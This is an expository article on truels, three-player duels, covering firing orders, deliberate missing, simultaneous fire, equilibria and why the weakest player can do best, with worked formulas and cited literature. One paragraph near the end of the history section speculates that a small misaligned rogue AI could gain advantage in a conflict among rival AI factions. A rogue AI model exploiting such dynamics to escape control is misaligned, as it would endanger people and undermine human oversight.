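# Truels and many-sided contests in which the weakest player survives

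## What a truel is and what counts as the weakest doing well

A truel is a duel among three players. Each player can try to eliminate one chosen opponent at a time, with a certain chance of success, and usually the last one standing wins. The literature mostly presents the game as a gunfight, so this chance is called the player's marksmanship. The letters a, b and c stand for the marksmanship of players A, B and C, where A is the best shot and C the worst.

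Suppose A hits with 80 percent of its shots, B with 60 percent and C with 40 percent, and a fair draw among the survivors decides who fires each shot. A wins least often, with a chance of about 30 percent, against 33 for B and 37 for C. These figures go back to the economist Martin Shubik, and *Survival of the Weakest in N-Person Duels and the Maintenance of Variation* (Archetti, 2011) sets out his calculation in full. The weakest player does best because A and B shoot at each other and C shoots at A, so nobody shoots at C while both of the others are standing. The result is surprising because A has not been handicapped, the others have made no pact against it, and all three are doing the best they can for themselves.

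### The rules that need settling

The puzzle has no answer until someone has fixed at least four things.

- The order of fire. A draw among the survivors may pick the shooter before every shot (random order), the players may shoot in a fixed and repeating sequence, or all survivors may fire at once. Only simultaneous fire can leave nobody alive.
- Ammunition. Players may have unlimited shots or a fixed number of them. Some versions limit the number of rounds instead, or let chance end the contest after any shot.
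- Abstention, which means deliberately missing or passing a turn. Mastrakoulis and Kehagias (2024), in *Static Nuel Games with Terminal Payoff*, forbid it, and their contest then ends sooner or later with probability one, because every turn carries some chance of a hit. If players may pass, they can go on passing for ever, and someone has to decide what that peace is worth to them.
- What the players want. They may care only about being the sole survivor, or they may be content to survive in company.

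Nearly every version also assumes that a single hit eliminates a player, that each player shoots equally well at either opponent, and that all three know how accurate the others are.

Authors differ on what the players want. Mastrakoulis and Kehagias give the sole survivor a payoff of one and everyone else nothing. Kilgour (1971), in *The simultaneous truel*, assumed that each player cares only about its own survival. Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000), in *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, assumed that a player wants first to survive, then to have as few surviving opponents as possible, and then, if one opponent is left, to have the one it minds less.

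These differences matter most when players may pass. *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel* (2023) cites a remark by the computer scientist Donald Knuth that an opponent concerned only with survival has no reason to shoot a player who passes. Three players who want only to live can therefore all survive by passing every time. Bossert and colleagues showed that under the ranked goals, at least one player always shoots another if all are perfect shots, whether they fire in turn or together.

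Changing only the order of fire changes the result. In *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, Ferguson has the same three players, with marksmanship 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, shoot in a fixed rotation with passing allowed. C now does best by passing until one of the others is eliminated, and its chance of winning rises to 48 percent, against 33 percent for A and 19 percent for B. C is still the favourite, but B is now in last place instead of A, who was last under random order.

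### What it means to play well

All these figures assume that the players have reached an equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Amengual and Toral, in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, show how players might reach one by reasoning. In their example, A never misses, B hits with 80 percent of its shots and C with 50 percent, and the order of fire is random.

If A and B both aim at C, and C aims at B, C wins 7.2 percent of the time. C can raise this to 8.5 percent by switching to A. B then switches to A as well, which raises its chance of winning from 48.1 to 54.1 percent. That leaves A with 24.2 percent, which it raises to 29.0 by switching from C to B. The switching stops here because no player can do better by changing only its own target. Amengual and Toral report that the players end up with these same targets from any starting point and in whatever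 order they reconsider.

C finishes with 36.2 percent. Its own change of target added little more than one percentage point, and the changes A and B made, each for its own benefit, added almost 28.

Strategies form an equilibrium when no player can do better by changing only their own strategy, even if the players dislike the outcome. For games played in turns, authors often require the stricter condition of subgame perfection, under which the strategies must form an equilibrium from every point in the game onward, including points that play would never reach. This rules out threats that a player would not carry out when the time came.

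### The duel as a starting point

With two players there is no choice of target, and under random order the better shot always has the advantage. Let P be the probability that A beats B. On any turn A gets to fire half the time and hits with probability a, so A wins on that turn with probability a/2. In the same way, B wins on that turn with probability b/2. If neither happens, the two of them are back where they started and A's chance is again P. Hence

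P = a/2 + (1 − a/2 − b/2)P,

and solving for P gives

P = a/(a + b).

The first hit decides the duel, and misses only delay it. The odds that A makes the first hit are a to b. Since a is greater than b, A wins more than half the time. A's chance of winning depends only on the ratio of a to b, so A wins two times in three whether a and b are 0.8 and 0.4 or 0.2 and 0.1.

This can change when the players take turns, because shooting first is an advantage. A player with marksmanship x who shoots first against one with marksmanship y wins with probability x/(x + y − xy). Amengual and Toral point out that a worse shot with marksmanship b is therefore the favourite against a better shot with marksmanship a if the worse shot goes first and b is greater than a/(1 + a). Against an opponent who hits 80 percent of the time, the threshold is about 44 percent, and a player who hits 60 percent of the time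 wins 65 percent of duels when shooting first. If a coin decides who starts, the better shot is the favourite again.

Random order is a good starting point because it gives nobody an advantage from when they shoot, and the weaker player is never the favourite in a random-order duel. If C does well in a random-order truel, it must be because there are three players and they choose whom to shoot.

### A benchmark for the weakest player

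Saying that C does well requires some idea of how well C ought to do. A convenient answer comes from players who do not think at all and pick one of their two opponents by the toss of a coin. Toral and Amengual, in *Distribution of winners in truel games*, found that under random order these players win with probabilities

a/(a + b + c), b/(a + b + c) and c/(a + b + c).

A short calculation shows why. Let S = a + b + c. Each player splits its fire evenly between the other two, so the first to fall is B with probability (a + c)/2S and C with probability (a + b)/2S. If B falls first, A then beats C with probability a/(a + c). If C falls first, A then beats B with probability a/(a + b). Multiplying the probabilities along each route gives a/2S, so A wins with probability a/S. The same argument gives b/S for B and c/S for C. These probabilities stay the same if passing is one more equally likely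 option, because it slows all three players by the same factor.

A player's strength share is its marksmanship divided by the total for all players. The players in the opening example have shares of 44, 33 and 22 percent. In contests where strength means troops, money or computing power, the share is calculated from those instead, assuming that they convert into fighting ability at the same rate for everyone. Players might fire blindly because they do not know how good their opponents are, as Dorraki, Allison and Abbott (2019) observe in *Truels and strategies for survival*. The strength share can therefore be read as how well a player's strength would let it do if nobody could tell who was strong.

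The chance-to-share ratio is a player's probability of winning divided by its strength share. A ratio above 1 means the player does better than its strength suggests. When all three players in the opening example choose their targets deliberately, the ratio is about 1.67 for C, exactly 1 for B and 0.67 for A. In a random-order duel, the ratio is 1 for both players, however well they shoot.

When players fire in random order, random targeting gives each player a probability of winning exactly equal to their strength share. This need not hold under a fixed sequence or simultaneous fire, so there the share is only a point of comparison. If all the players can be eliminated at once, the probabilities of winning may add up to less than 1, and every player may have a ratio below 1.

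### Three claims that sound alike

"Survival of the weakest" can mean that the weakest player does better than its share, that it is the most likely winner, or merely that it continues to exist. The best-known version of the puzzle shows how much these meanings differ. *Truel in the Sun* (2020), a mathematics column, describes three gunmen, Arnold, Bert and Charlie, who take turns firing in that order until one is left. Arnold hits 30 percent of the time, Bert never misses, and Charlie hits half the time.

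Arnold's best opening move is to miss on purpose. Bert then shoots Charlie, the more dangerous of his two opponents, and Arnold gets one shot at Bert. If it misses, Bert kills him. So Arnold wins 30 percent of the time, Bert wins 70 percent, and Charlie, the second-best shot, never wins.

Arnold's strength share is 0.3 out of 1.8, or about 17 percent, which makes his ratio 1.8. He does far better than his share and is certain to be one of the last two alive. But with this order of fire, the best shot wins more than twice as often as he does, so the puzzle does not show that the worst shot usually wins.

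Remaining in existence is the weakest of the three claims, and how much it is worth depends on what the player wants. *Truel in the Sun* also describes three perfect shots with one bullet each, firing in a fixed order. The first does best to shoot in the air, because he is then unarmed and no longer a threat. The other two fight each other, and he survives alongside the winner. That is a complete success if he wants only to live, but worth nothing if he wants to be the sole survivor.

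### Where the problem came from

Three-cornered duels appeared in fiction before anyone analysed them. Frederick Marryat put one in his novel *Mr. Midshipman Easy* in 1836, with each man aiming at the next around the circle. The mathematical problem began in puzzle books. Hubert Phillips included it in one in 1937. Ferguson, like Toral and Amengual, traces it only as far back as a collection that Kinnaird published in 1946.

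Shubik brought the problem into the social sciences in his 1954 essay *Does the Fittest Necessarily Survive?* and devised the version with a random draw before each shot. He introduced the word "truel" in a 1964 book, and Richard Epstein coined it independently in 1967.

D. Marc Kilgour developed the full game theory of truels in the 1970s, and Kehagias (2023), in *On the Nash Equilibria of a Duel with Terminal Payoffs*, credits him with the first rigorous treatment. Kilgour first studied truels in which the players fire simultaneously, and found that in many cases the poorest marksman has the greatest chance of survival. In 1975 he turned to truels in which the players fire in a fixed order. In *Equilibrium points of Infinite Sequential Truels* (1977), he worked out all of their equilibria in which a player's choice depends only on who is still alive and whose turn it is. Some truels have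 several such equilibria and others have none. Later authors often date the paper on simultaneous fire to 1972 and *Equilibrium points* to 1978, but the publisher lists them under 1971 and 1977.

Several powerful AI systems, or groups of systems and people, might come to act as rival factions, some aligned with human aims and some not. Each might treat the strongest of the others as its main danger. If such a conflict resembles a truel closely enough, a minor rogue system, meaning a misaligned AI that no developer or state controls, could be better placed than its share of resources suggests.

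## Random firing order: why the two strongest aim at each other

When players fire in random order, the first hit turns the truel into a duel, in which a player with marksmanship x beats one with marksmanship y with probability x/(x + y). The players' only decision is whom to aim at while all three are standing.

After a miss, the same three players remain and the next shooter is drawn in the same way, so the choice of target matters only if the shot hits. It then determines whom the shooter faces in the duel. If A hits B, A faces C and wins with probability a/(a + c). If A hits C, A faces B and wins with probability a/(a + b), which is smaller because b is greater than c. A therefore aims at B. B and C would each rather face the other than face A, so both aim at A and no one aims at C.

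This rule, under which every player aims at its strongest opponent, is called strongest-opponent targeting. A player can follow it without guessing anyone's plans, because the same one of the two duels is better for that player whatever the others do. *Truel in the Sun* gives the same reasoning, from a 1997 article by Kilgour and Brams, for any truel in which players fire one at a time and may not pass, whether or not the firing order is random.

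### What a change of target is worth

Whichever opponent each player aims at, while all three are standing A makes the first hit with probability a/S, B with b/S and C with c/S, where S = a + b + c as before. Each player's chance of winning is therefore a sum of three parts, one for each player who might hit first. A player who changes target alters only the part in which they hit first.

In Amengual and Toral's example, the players have marksmanship 1, 0.8 and 0.5. A player that switches its aim to its strongest opponent therefore gains the same amount wherever the other two aim. The gain is about 5 percentage points for A, 6 for B and 1 for C.

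The effects on the other players are much larger. When A turns on B, B loses 19 points and C gains 14. When B turns on A, A loses 19 points and C gains 13. A and B would both do better if they both aimed at C first, but each would gain by breaking an agreement to do so, and they have no way to enforce one under the rules.

### Solving for the chances of winning

Let P(A) be A's chance of winning while all three are standing. Each player has a one-in-three chance of taking the next shot. A gets the shot and hits B with probability a/3, and then has to beat C. If B or C gets the shot and hits, A is out. If the shot misses, A's chance is P(A) again. So

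P(A) = (a/3) × a/(a + c) + (1 − S/3)P(A).

Moving the last term to the left gives (S/3)P(A) = (a/3) × a/(a + c), and hence

P(A) = a²/((a + c)S).

B can win only if A falls first. Either B or C may make that hit, and B must then beat C:

P(B) = ((b + c)/3) × b/(b + c) + (1 − S/3)P(B),

which simplifies to

P(B) = b/S.

C reaches the duel whoever makes the first hit. It meets A if A has hit B, and it meets B if A has fallen:

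P(C) = (a/3) × c/(a + c) + ((b + c)/3) × c/(b + c) + (1 − S/3)P(C),

so that

P(C) = c(2a + c)/((a + c)S).

These are Shubik's results, and Archetti derives them in the same way. Ferguson mistakenly prints 2a + b in the formula for C, but his own figure for C's chance requires 2a + c.

When A, B and C have marksmanship 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, S is 1.8. A makes the first hit 44.4 percent of the time and then beats C in two duels out of three, so A's probability of winning is 0.296. B or C makes the first hit the other 55.6 percent of the time, and B then beats C in three duels out of five, so B's probability is 0.333. C's probability is 0.370, the sum of 0.148 from beating A after B has fallen and 0.222 from beating B after A has fallen.

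### C gains exactly what A loses

B's chance of winning, b/S, is exactly its strength share, just as it is under random targeting. Deliberate aiming does nothing for B, good or bad, and only moves probability from A to C. The amount it moves is

ac/((a + c)S),

which is 14.8 percentage points in the example with 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4.

This amount is the probability that A hits B and then loses to C. It is C's whole gain because C gets only its strength share from the contests in which B or C makes the first hit and eliminates A. Overall, B wins this way with probability b/S and C with probability c/S. A makes the first hit with probability a/S, which is A's own share, but A must then fight C, and each of those duels that C wins adds to C's share.

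C's chance-to-share ratio comes to

(2a + c)/(a + c), or 1 + a/(a + c).

This ratio is always between 1.5 and 2. It is close to 1.5 when C is almost as good a shot as A, and it approaches 2 as C becomes much weaker. It does not depend on B's marksmanship. A's ratio is a/(a + c), which is always below 1.

The ratio is highest for the weakest players, but they still rarely win. Suppose A has 60 percent of the total strength, B has 39 percent and C has 1 percent. C then wins 1.98 percent of the time. It always outlasts one of its much stronger rivals, because neither fires at it while the other is standing, but it then almost always loses the duel. Whatever the players' strengths, C wins less than half the time, because it is the worse shot in every final duel.

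### When C is the likeliest winner

For C to be the favourite, it must have a better chance than A and a better chance than B. It has a better chance than A when c(2a + c) is greater than a². Adding a² to both sides turns this into (a + c)² > 2a², and so

c > (√2 − 1)a, or about 0.414a.

It has a better chance than B when c(2a + c) is greater than b(a + c). Solving this for c gives

c > b/2 − a + √(a² + b²/4).

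If B is almost as good a shot as A, C needs at least 0.618 of A's marksmanship to have the best chance of surviving. If B is much weaker than A, C needs only a little more than half of B's marksmanship to be more likely to survive than B, but it still needs 0.414a to overtake A. Overtaking B is harder than overtaking A when b is more than about 71 percent of a.

In the standard examples, C is only slightly above these thresholds. When A and B hit with 80 and 60 percent of their shots, C needs to hit with about 35.4 percent and hits with 40. When A and B hit with 100 and 80 percent, C needs about 47.7 percent and hits with 50. If C hit with only 35 percent in the first example, B would be the favourite by a fraction of a percentage point.

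Together, the conditions mean that C cannot be the likeliest winner of a random-order truel with less than 19.5 percent of the total strength. C has exactly that share when a, b and c are in the ratio 1 to 0.707 to 0.414, and each player then wins a third of the time. With a smaller share, C's chance of winning can still exceed its share of the total strength.

The table applies the formulas to both standard examples and to three cases in which C falls short.

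| Marksmanship of A, B, C | C's strength share | A wins | B wins | C wins | C's ratio | Likeliest winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 22.2% | 29.6% | 33.3% | 37.0% | 1.67 | C |
| 1, 0.8, 0.5 | 21.7% | 29.0% | 34.8% | 36.2% | 1.67 | C |
| 1, 0.5, 0.3 | 16.7% | 42.7% | 27.8% | 29.5% | 1.77 | A |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 10.5% | 38.8% | 42.1% | 19.1% | 1.82 | B |
| 0.6, 0.39, 0.01 | 1.0% | 59.0% | 39.0% | 2.0% | 1.98 | A |

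Amengual and Toral (2005), in *A Markov chain analysis of truels*, point out that only the ratios b/a and c/a affect the chances. Halving everyone's marksmanship doubles the expected number of shots and changes nothing else. They could therefore set a to 1 and map the favourite for every possible pair of values for b and c. The formulas make A the favourite in about 52 percent of the map, C in 28 percent and B in 19 percent.

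Toral and Amengual also considered truels among players whose marksmanship is drawn at random, evenly between 0 and 1. Under random order, the best shots still win most often. Averaging the formulas over all such truels gives A a 42 percent chance of winning, B 32 percent and C 26 percent. Their average strength shares are 52, 32 and 15 percent.

In the passage that *Truel in the Sun* quotes, Kilgour and Brams count "the weakness of being the best marksman" among the findings that hold under many different rules. Under random order, it always holds in the sense that the best shot wins less often than its strength would suggest, but the best shot is often no likelier to lose than its rivals are.

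### Players who are nearly equal

C gains the most when the players are almost equally accurate. Ferguson notes that if B is slightly less accurate than A, and C slightly less accurate than B, the chances of winning are close to one sixth for A, one third for B and one half for C. If all three were exactly equal, nobody would be the obvious target and each would win a third of the time. A tiny difference in skill can therefore make C about three times as likely to win as A, provided that everyone can see the difference.

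Becoming a better shot always helps a player whose rank stays the same, but overtaking someone can lower the player's chance of winning. Suppose A and B hit with 80 and 60 percent of their shots. If C improves from 59 to 61 percent, it replaces B as the second-best shot, and its chance of winning falls from about 47 percent to 30.

Ferguson studied truels in which players choose their own accuracy. They choose one after another, each knowing the earlier choices, and no two may choose the same level. They then fight the truel, firing in random order. In equilibrium, the first to choose takes 0.5, the second takes 1, and the third goes just below 0.5. Their chances of winning are about 25, 33 and 42 percent, respectively. The third player could have chosen an accuracy just below 1, but does better with about half that. If the first player had chosen anything higher than 0.5, the second would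 have gone slightly below the first and the third slightly below the second, leaving the first with little more than one chance in six of winning.

### Why C does not pass

Under random order, C never gains by deliberately missing, even though A and B are aiming at each other. Archetti explains that missing leaves C in the same position, with three players standing, while hitting A puts C in a duel with B, which is always better for C.

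In the opening example, C's chance of winning is 37.0 percent while all three are standing. It rises to 40 percent if A falls and drops to 33.3 percent if B falls. C therefore prefers hitting A to passing, and passing to hitting B. Passing every time until A or B fell would lower C's chance to 36.2 percent.

The same ordering holds for any three levels of marksmanship. C's overall chance is an average of its chances in the two possible duels, and its chance is better against B. Passing is attractive only when a successful shot gives the surviving opponent the next turn, as it can in a fixed order. Here, a new draw decides who shoots first in the duel, and C is as likely to be chosen as B.

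A and B have even less reason to pass. A's chance of winning rises from 29.6 to 66.7 percent if it hits B, and B's rises from 33.3 to 60 percent if it hits A.

### What the result assumes

The players must know who is stronger. They do not need exact figures, since each one has only to tell which of its two opponents is the better shot. Suppose they get this right with probability q each time they shoot, and otherwise aim at the weaker opponent by mistake. C's chance of winning is then

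c/S + (2q − 1) × ac/((a + c)S).

When q is one half, the players are in effect guessing which opponent is stronger, and C gets exactly its share. C gets more than its share at any higher q, but needs a much higher q to be the favourite. In the example with 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the players must identify the stronger opponent at least seven times in eight, or C falls behind B. If they are right three times in four, A is the favourite with a 37 percent chance of winning, and C has just under 30 percent.

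Each player must also be able to attack one opponent and spare the other. Archetti observes that this condition fits a physical fight better than competition for a shared resource, where whatever one contestant takes is lost to all the others. If all three players' attacks are equally likely to fall on either opponent, C's advantage disappears.

The reasoning above relies on a player having the same chance of hitting each opponent. If B were harder to hit than C, A might prefer to aim at C, but it would also have a further reason to remove B while C is there to draw some of the danger away, because B would be harder to hit in the duel too. In the same example, if A still hit C with 80 percent of its shots, it would keep aiming at B until its accuracy against B fell to 20 percent. A target that shoots back when attacked would also change the calculation, because attacking it would be dangerous.

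Comparing duels is enough to determine the targets only because there are three players. With four or more, a hit leaves at least three survivors, who must choose targets again.

There must also be something to gain from being the last one standing, but the winner need not take everything. If the runner-up receives a smaller prize, anyone who reaches the duel is sure of at least that much and still wants to face the weaker opponent. The targets therefore stay the same, and C is better off because it always reaches the duel. If the two prizes were equal, the players would no longer care which opponent they hit.

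Finally, a hit must remove the target without making the shooter any stronger. Toral and Amengual examined a version in which the players hold different opinions and try to convert one another. A convert then argues for the new opinion, so each success adds an advocate. The players still do best to target the opponent with the most persuasive opinion, but opinions with persuasive strengths of 1, 0.8 and 0.5 prevail about 39, 38 and 23 percent of the time. The weakest opinion now does barely better than its 22 percent share of the total strength.

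## Fixed order, simultaneous fire and deliberate missing

C can gain by missing on purpose when the players shoot in a fixed order, because if C hits one opponent, the other shoots next and has only C left to aim at. C never gains this way when the order is random.

### The classic puzzle

Futility Closet (2010) prints a version of the truel from David Silverman's 1971 book *Your Move*. C hits one time in three, B hits two times in three, and A never misses. They fire in the order C, B, A, repeating until one is left. Any of them may fire into the air.

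The solution starts from A's turn. If all three players are still standing, A can remove either opponent, but the other then gets a shot at A. A would rather face C, so it shoots B. B knows this, so it must use its only turn to fire at A. *3-way shootout* adds that A cannot do better by waiting, since both of the others would keep firing at it. The first round therefore always removes A or B.

In a duel against B, C wins 3/7 of the time if it fires first and 1/7 if it fires second. Against A, it wins 1/3 of the time if it fires first and never if it fires second.

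If C opens by firing into the air, B hits A with probability 2/3, and C then has the first shot against B. Otherwise A kills B, and C has one shot at A. C's chance of winning is

2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63, or 39.7 percent.

B wins 24/63 of the time and A 14/63.

If C aims at A instead, it hits with probability 1/3 and must then face B with B firing first. If it misses, it is in the same position as if it had fired into the air. Its chance is

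1/3 × 1/7 + 2/3 × 25/63 = 59/189, or 31.2 percent.

Aiming at B is worse still, because A kills C at once if the shot hits. C's chance of survival is therefore 2/3 × 25/63 = 50/189, or 26.5 percent.

| C's opening shot | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into the air | 22.2% | 38.1% | 39.7% |
| At A | 14.8% | 54.0% | 31.2% |
| At B | 48.1% | 25.4% | 26.5% |

Whichever opponent C fires at, the other one benefits. Compared with passing, firing at A lowers C's chance of winning by 8.5 percentage points and raises B's by almost 16. Hitting A is worse for C than passing only because B fires next. If C could hit A and still shoot first in the duel with B, it would win 42.9 percent of the time, which is better than passing.

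C has a sixth of the total strength, so its chance of winning is about 2.4 times its share. Under random order this ratio cannot exceed 2, and A, B and C would win 37.5, 33.3 and 29.2 percent of the time.

### When missing is best

Suppose again that A never misses and that B fires directly after C. If C passes, it wins with probability

bc/(b + c − bc) + (1 − b)c.

If it hits A, it wins with probability

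(1 − b)c/(b + c − bc).

Passing is better when the first expression is larger, which simplifies to

c(1 − b)² > 1 − 3b + b².

When b exceeds (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382, the right-hand side is negative and C should pass whatever its accuracy. If b is below about 0.318, C should always fire at A, because passing would be better only if C were a better shot than B. Between those values, the choice depends on C's accuracy. For example, when B hits 35 percent of the time, C should pass if it hits more than about 17 percent of the time and fire at A otherwise.

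When B is a poor shot, C can do better by firing at A than by missing deliberately. Suppose A, B and C have marksmanship 1, 0.3 and 0.1. B is unlikely to eliminate A for C, and B is not very dangerous to C even with the first shot. C wins 18.9 percent of the time after hitting A and 15.1 percent after a miss. Because C rarely hits, firing at A raises its overall chance only to 15.5 percent. Ferguson states that the player with the lowest accuracy always fires into the ground, which is true for his example of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 but not for this one.

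The threshold changes if A, not B, fires directly after C. When C passes, A kills B and C gets one shot at A, so passing gives C a winning probability of c. Passing is better whenever c is greater than (1 − 2b)/(1 − b), which always holds if b is at least one half. The three gunmen in *Truel in the Sun* fire in this order, and the second-best shot hits with probability one half. Arnold wins 30 percent of the time if he misses on purpose, but only 3/13, or 23 percent, once he has hit Bert.

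Because of these two thresholds, the worst and the middle shot can both be willing to swap turns, a possibility considered in *Game of the truel* (Xu, 2012). Suppose C hits 20 percent of the time, B 40 percent, and A always. In the order C, B, A, C passes and wins 27.4 percent of the time, while B wins 24.6 percent and A 48 percent. In the order B, C, A, C no longer passes if B has missed, because A will kill B next unless C hits A first. A therefore has to survive two shots before firing instead of one. C's chance of winning rises slightly to 27.8 percent, B's rises to 33.8, and A's falls to 38.4.

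### When the best shot can miss

Toral and Amengual give the condition for any three levels of marksmanship, with the players firing from worst to best. C should aim at A if

g = a²(1 − b)²(1 − c) − b²c − ab(1 − bc)

is positive, and pass if it is negative.

The formula comes from the same comparison as before. If C keeps passing, A and B fight until one falls. B, who fires first, survives with probability b/(a + b − ab), and A survives with probability a(1 − b)/(a + b − ab). Either way, C starts the duel that follows. If C hits A instead, it fights B with B starting. The expression g is C's chance of winning after hitting A minus its chance of winning by waiting, with the denominators and a common factor of c cleared. Setting a to 1 gives the earlier condition for the case where the best shot never misses.

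If A and B are equally good shots, g is always negative, so C passes however weak they both are. By hitting one of them, C would lose the first shot in the duel that follows without getting a weaker opponent.

The absolute level of accuracy also matters, which it does not under random order. C should pass when the players' accuracies are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, but shoot at A when they are 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04, although the ratios are the same. When most shots miss, firing first gives little advantage, and the fixed sequence behaves almost like a random draw. C's choice then makes little difference, since it wins 37.5 percent of the time by shooting and 37.2 percent by passing.

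In Toral and Amengual's truels, where each player's marksmanship is drawn at random, players who never miss win most often when the firing order is random. When the players fire from worst to best, the most common winner hits about 57 percent of the time.

All of this assumes that A and B keep firing at each other. If their choices can depend on earlier play, there are also equilibria in which they hold back, and in some of these the strongest player is the favourite.

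### Random shots and shots at oneself

C can also avoid hitting A without passing. Dorraki and colleagues simulated a million truels for each combination of the players' accuracies, with the players firing in order from worst to best and the best never missing. A and B always fired at each other. The simulations tested several rules for C, including firing at a random target and firing at itself.

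They compared the rules by how often each made the weakest player the most likely winner across all the combinations. Passing did so over a far larger range than aiming at the strongest opponent. Choosing at random between the two opponents did so over only a narrow range. The weakest player was never the favourite if it chose at random among all three players, including itself, or if it always fired at itself. Switching at random between firing at itself and firing into the air made it the favourite over a large range.

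The last result reflects the value of the shots that go into the air, not any benefit from self-harm. In the classic puzzle, C wins 39.7 percent of the time by passing and 26.5 percent by firing at itself, so tossing a coin between the two gives 33.1 percent. Firing at B also gives 26.5 percent, since A kills C at once if C hits B. Choosing at random between A and B as targets gives 28.8 percent.

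In the classic puzzle, a player that cannot tell its opponents apart does better to fire into the air than at a random opponent. It needs to know only that both opponents shoot well enough to make waiting worthwhile, not which one is stronger.

### Simultaneous fire

When everyone fires at once, hitting an opponent doesn't affect who shoots next. Two players can also be eliminated in the same round, which can't happen when players fire in turn. This can greatly help the weakest player or remove its advantage entirely.

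Kilgour analysed truels in which the players fire simultaneously and may not pass. Play ends when at most one player is left or when every survivor has used a fixed number of shots. He found many cases in which the worst marksman is the most likely to survive, and in those cases the game has only one equilibrium.

The limit on shots matters because Kilgour's players care only about their own survival. With one shot each, everyone fires at once and no second round follows, so a player's choice of target has no effect on whether that player lives. Every pattern of targets is therefore an equilibrium. With two shots each, the first can help the shooter survive by removing someone who might fire in the second round, but the last shot never affects the shooter's own survival.

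Limiting the number of rounds also means that a player can survive without being the only survivor. If A, B and C have marksmanship 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and each fires once, simultaneously, at their strongest opponent, C is certain to survive, while A survives 24 percent of the time and B 20 percent. C is the only survivor about 61 percent of the time.

With unlimited shots, a very poor player can be the most likely to win. The archive of rec.puzzles, an internet discussion group, contains calculations that James Allen made in 1993 in reply to questions from David Karr. In one case, the players hit with 50.5, 50 and 2 percent of their shots. The weakest has about 2 percent of the combined accuracy but wins 35.3 percent of the time, about 18 times its share. It is the favourite because the two stronger players often kill each other in the same round, so it wins without having to fight a duel.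 Even a player who never hit anything would win about a third of the time against the same opponents.

The weakest player's advantage can disappear when everyone shoots well. Karr had asked about players A, B and C with marksmanship 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. If all three aim at their strongest opponent, C wins 80 percent of the time, A 6 percent and B 4 percent. But B can do slightly better by firing at C. B survives the round only if A misses, which is unlikely, but because C is already firing at A, both of B's rivals may then fall in the same round.

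This change raises B's chance of winning from 3.6 to 4.4 percent and lowers C's from 80 to 15 percent. The players end up firing in a circle, A at B, B at C and C at A. The opposite circle is also an equilibrium, and there C wins only 4 percent of the time, despite a strength share of 24 percent. In both circles, the most likely result is that all three die.

The same thing happens with the more familiar hit probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. B gains less than a tenth of a percentage point by shooting at C instead of A, but C's chance of winning falls from 69 percent to 16. C's chance under simultaneous fire can therefore depend on a choice that makes almost no difference to B. If everyone's accuracy is halved, to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, aiming at the strongest opponent is an equilibrium again, and C wins 47 percent of the time, against 22 for B and 21 for A.

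### Perfect shots with likes and dislikes

If nobody ever misses, no player is weaker than another, so the players need some other reason to prefer one target. Kilgour and Brams studied this case in 1997, and Bossert and colleagues set out the results. Each player's antagonist is the opponent it less wants to survive. There can be at most one common non-antagonist, a player whose two opponents are each other's antagonists.

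In an ordinary truel, C is in this position because A and B would each rather face C than each other. Studying players who never miss separates the effect of being the preferred opponent from the effect of being weak.

Three players, X, Y and Z, fire in that order for a fixed number of rounds greater than one. Except at the very end, a player who shoots an opponent while all three are standing will be shot by the remaining player on the next turn, so choosing whom to shoot also decides who wins. If there is a common non-antagonist (a player who is neither opponent's antagonist), that player is always the sole survivor, whatever their place in the firing order.

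If no two players most dislike each other, the dislikes form a circle, and the number of rounds can decide the winner. Suppose X most dislikes Y, Y most dislikes Z, and Z most dislikes X. In a single round, X fires first, into the air. Y then shoots Z, because otherwise Z would shoot X and leave Y alive with Z. X and Y survive.

With two rounds, Z cannot let the last one begin with everyone alive. If neither X nor Y has fired by Z's first turn, Z will shoot X, and Y will then shoot Z and win. Y is content to wait for this, but X will die anyway and prefers Z to Y as the winner, so X opens by shooting Y. Z then shoots X and is the sole survivor.

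With a third round, Z can wait, because it would win if only two rounds were left. Y would rather X won, so Y shoots Z, and X shoots Y. X wins whenever the number of rounds is odd and greater than one, and Z wins whenever it is even. If the circle of dislikes runs the other way, Y wins in both cases.

In a single round in which X, Y and Z fire in that order, X is doomed if Y and Z both most dislike it, so it shoots the opponent it most dislikes, and the other opponent then shoots X. In every other case, X and Y survive and Z does not. If Z is a common non-antagonist, meaning that neither opponent most dislikes it, Z is therefore the sole survivor when it most dislikes X. When Z most dislikes Y, Y shoots it first and need not fear a reply.

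When three perfect shots fire simultaneously for one round, at most one survives in equilibrium. It is always an equilibrium for them to shoot in a circle, so that all three die. If one player is neither opponent's antagonist, there is also an equilibrium in which that player fires into the air and survives while the other two kill each other.

Adding more rounds removes the equilibrium with a survivor. One of the two doomed players can hold its fire, leaving the other alive to face the third player, whom neither was targeting. Those two then shoot each other in the next round. The player who held back dies either way, but it would rather nobody survived than one opponent did. The result depends on players caring about what happens after their own deaths. Bossert and colleagues also note that the players would have to coordinate to form a circle. If two of them shoot the same target, someone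 may survive.

### Could everyone pass for ever?

Somebody always fires in a truel with a fixed number of rounds. The oldest dispute about the puzzle concerns truels with no limit on rounds. Donald Knuth's *The triel: a new solution* (1973) argued that the best course is for everyone to pass, but only with exactly three players. Chow (1996), in *Archive discussion*, describes tracking down the paper and writing to Knuth, who agreed that it was seriously flawed.

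The idea does not depend on Knuth's proof. Long raised it against the standard solution of the puzzle with hit probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 1. Once everyone is firing into the ground, anyone who shoots at an opponent becomes a threat that the others must respond to. Players who value their own lives more than their opponents' deaths should therefore never be the first to shoot at someone.

David Seal replied that the players should score one for being the last survivor and nothing otherwise. He added that people who wanted only to live would not have joined the fight. Under this scoring, an endless truce is worth no more than death, so passing forever cannot be best for everyone.

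Karr saw a gap in this reply. If a stalemate is worthless to everyone, somebody should act, but it doesn't follow who. For example, three people in a sinking lifeboat will all drown unless one jumps, but the jumper has only a 1 percent chance of survival, so each would rather someone else jumped. For the truel, Karr closed the gap by considering the player who never misses. If either opponent ever fires, the target will be him, and he can do no better than to shoot the second-best marksman at his first opportunity. That gives him a 70 percent chance of winning.

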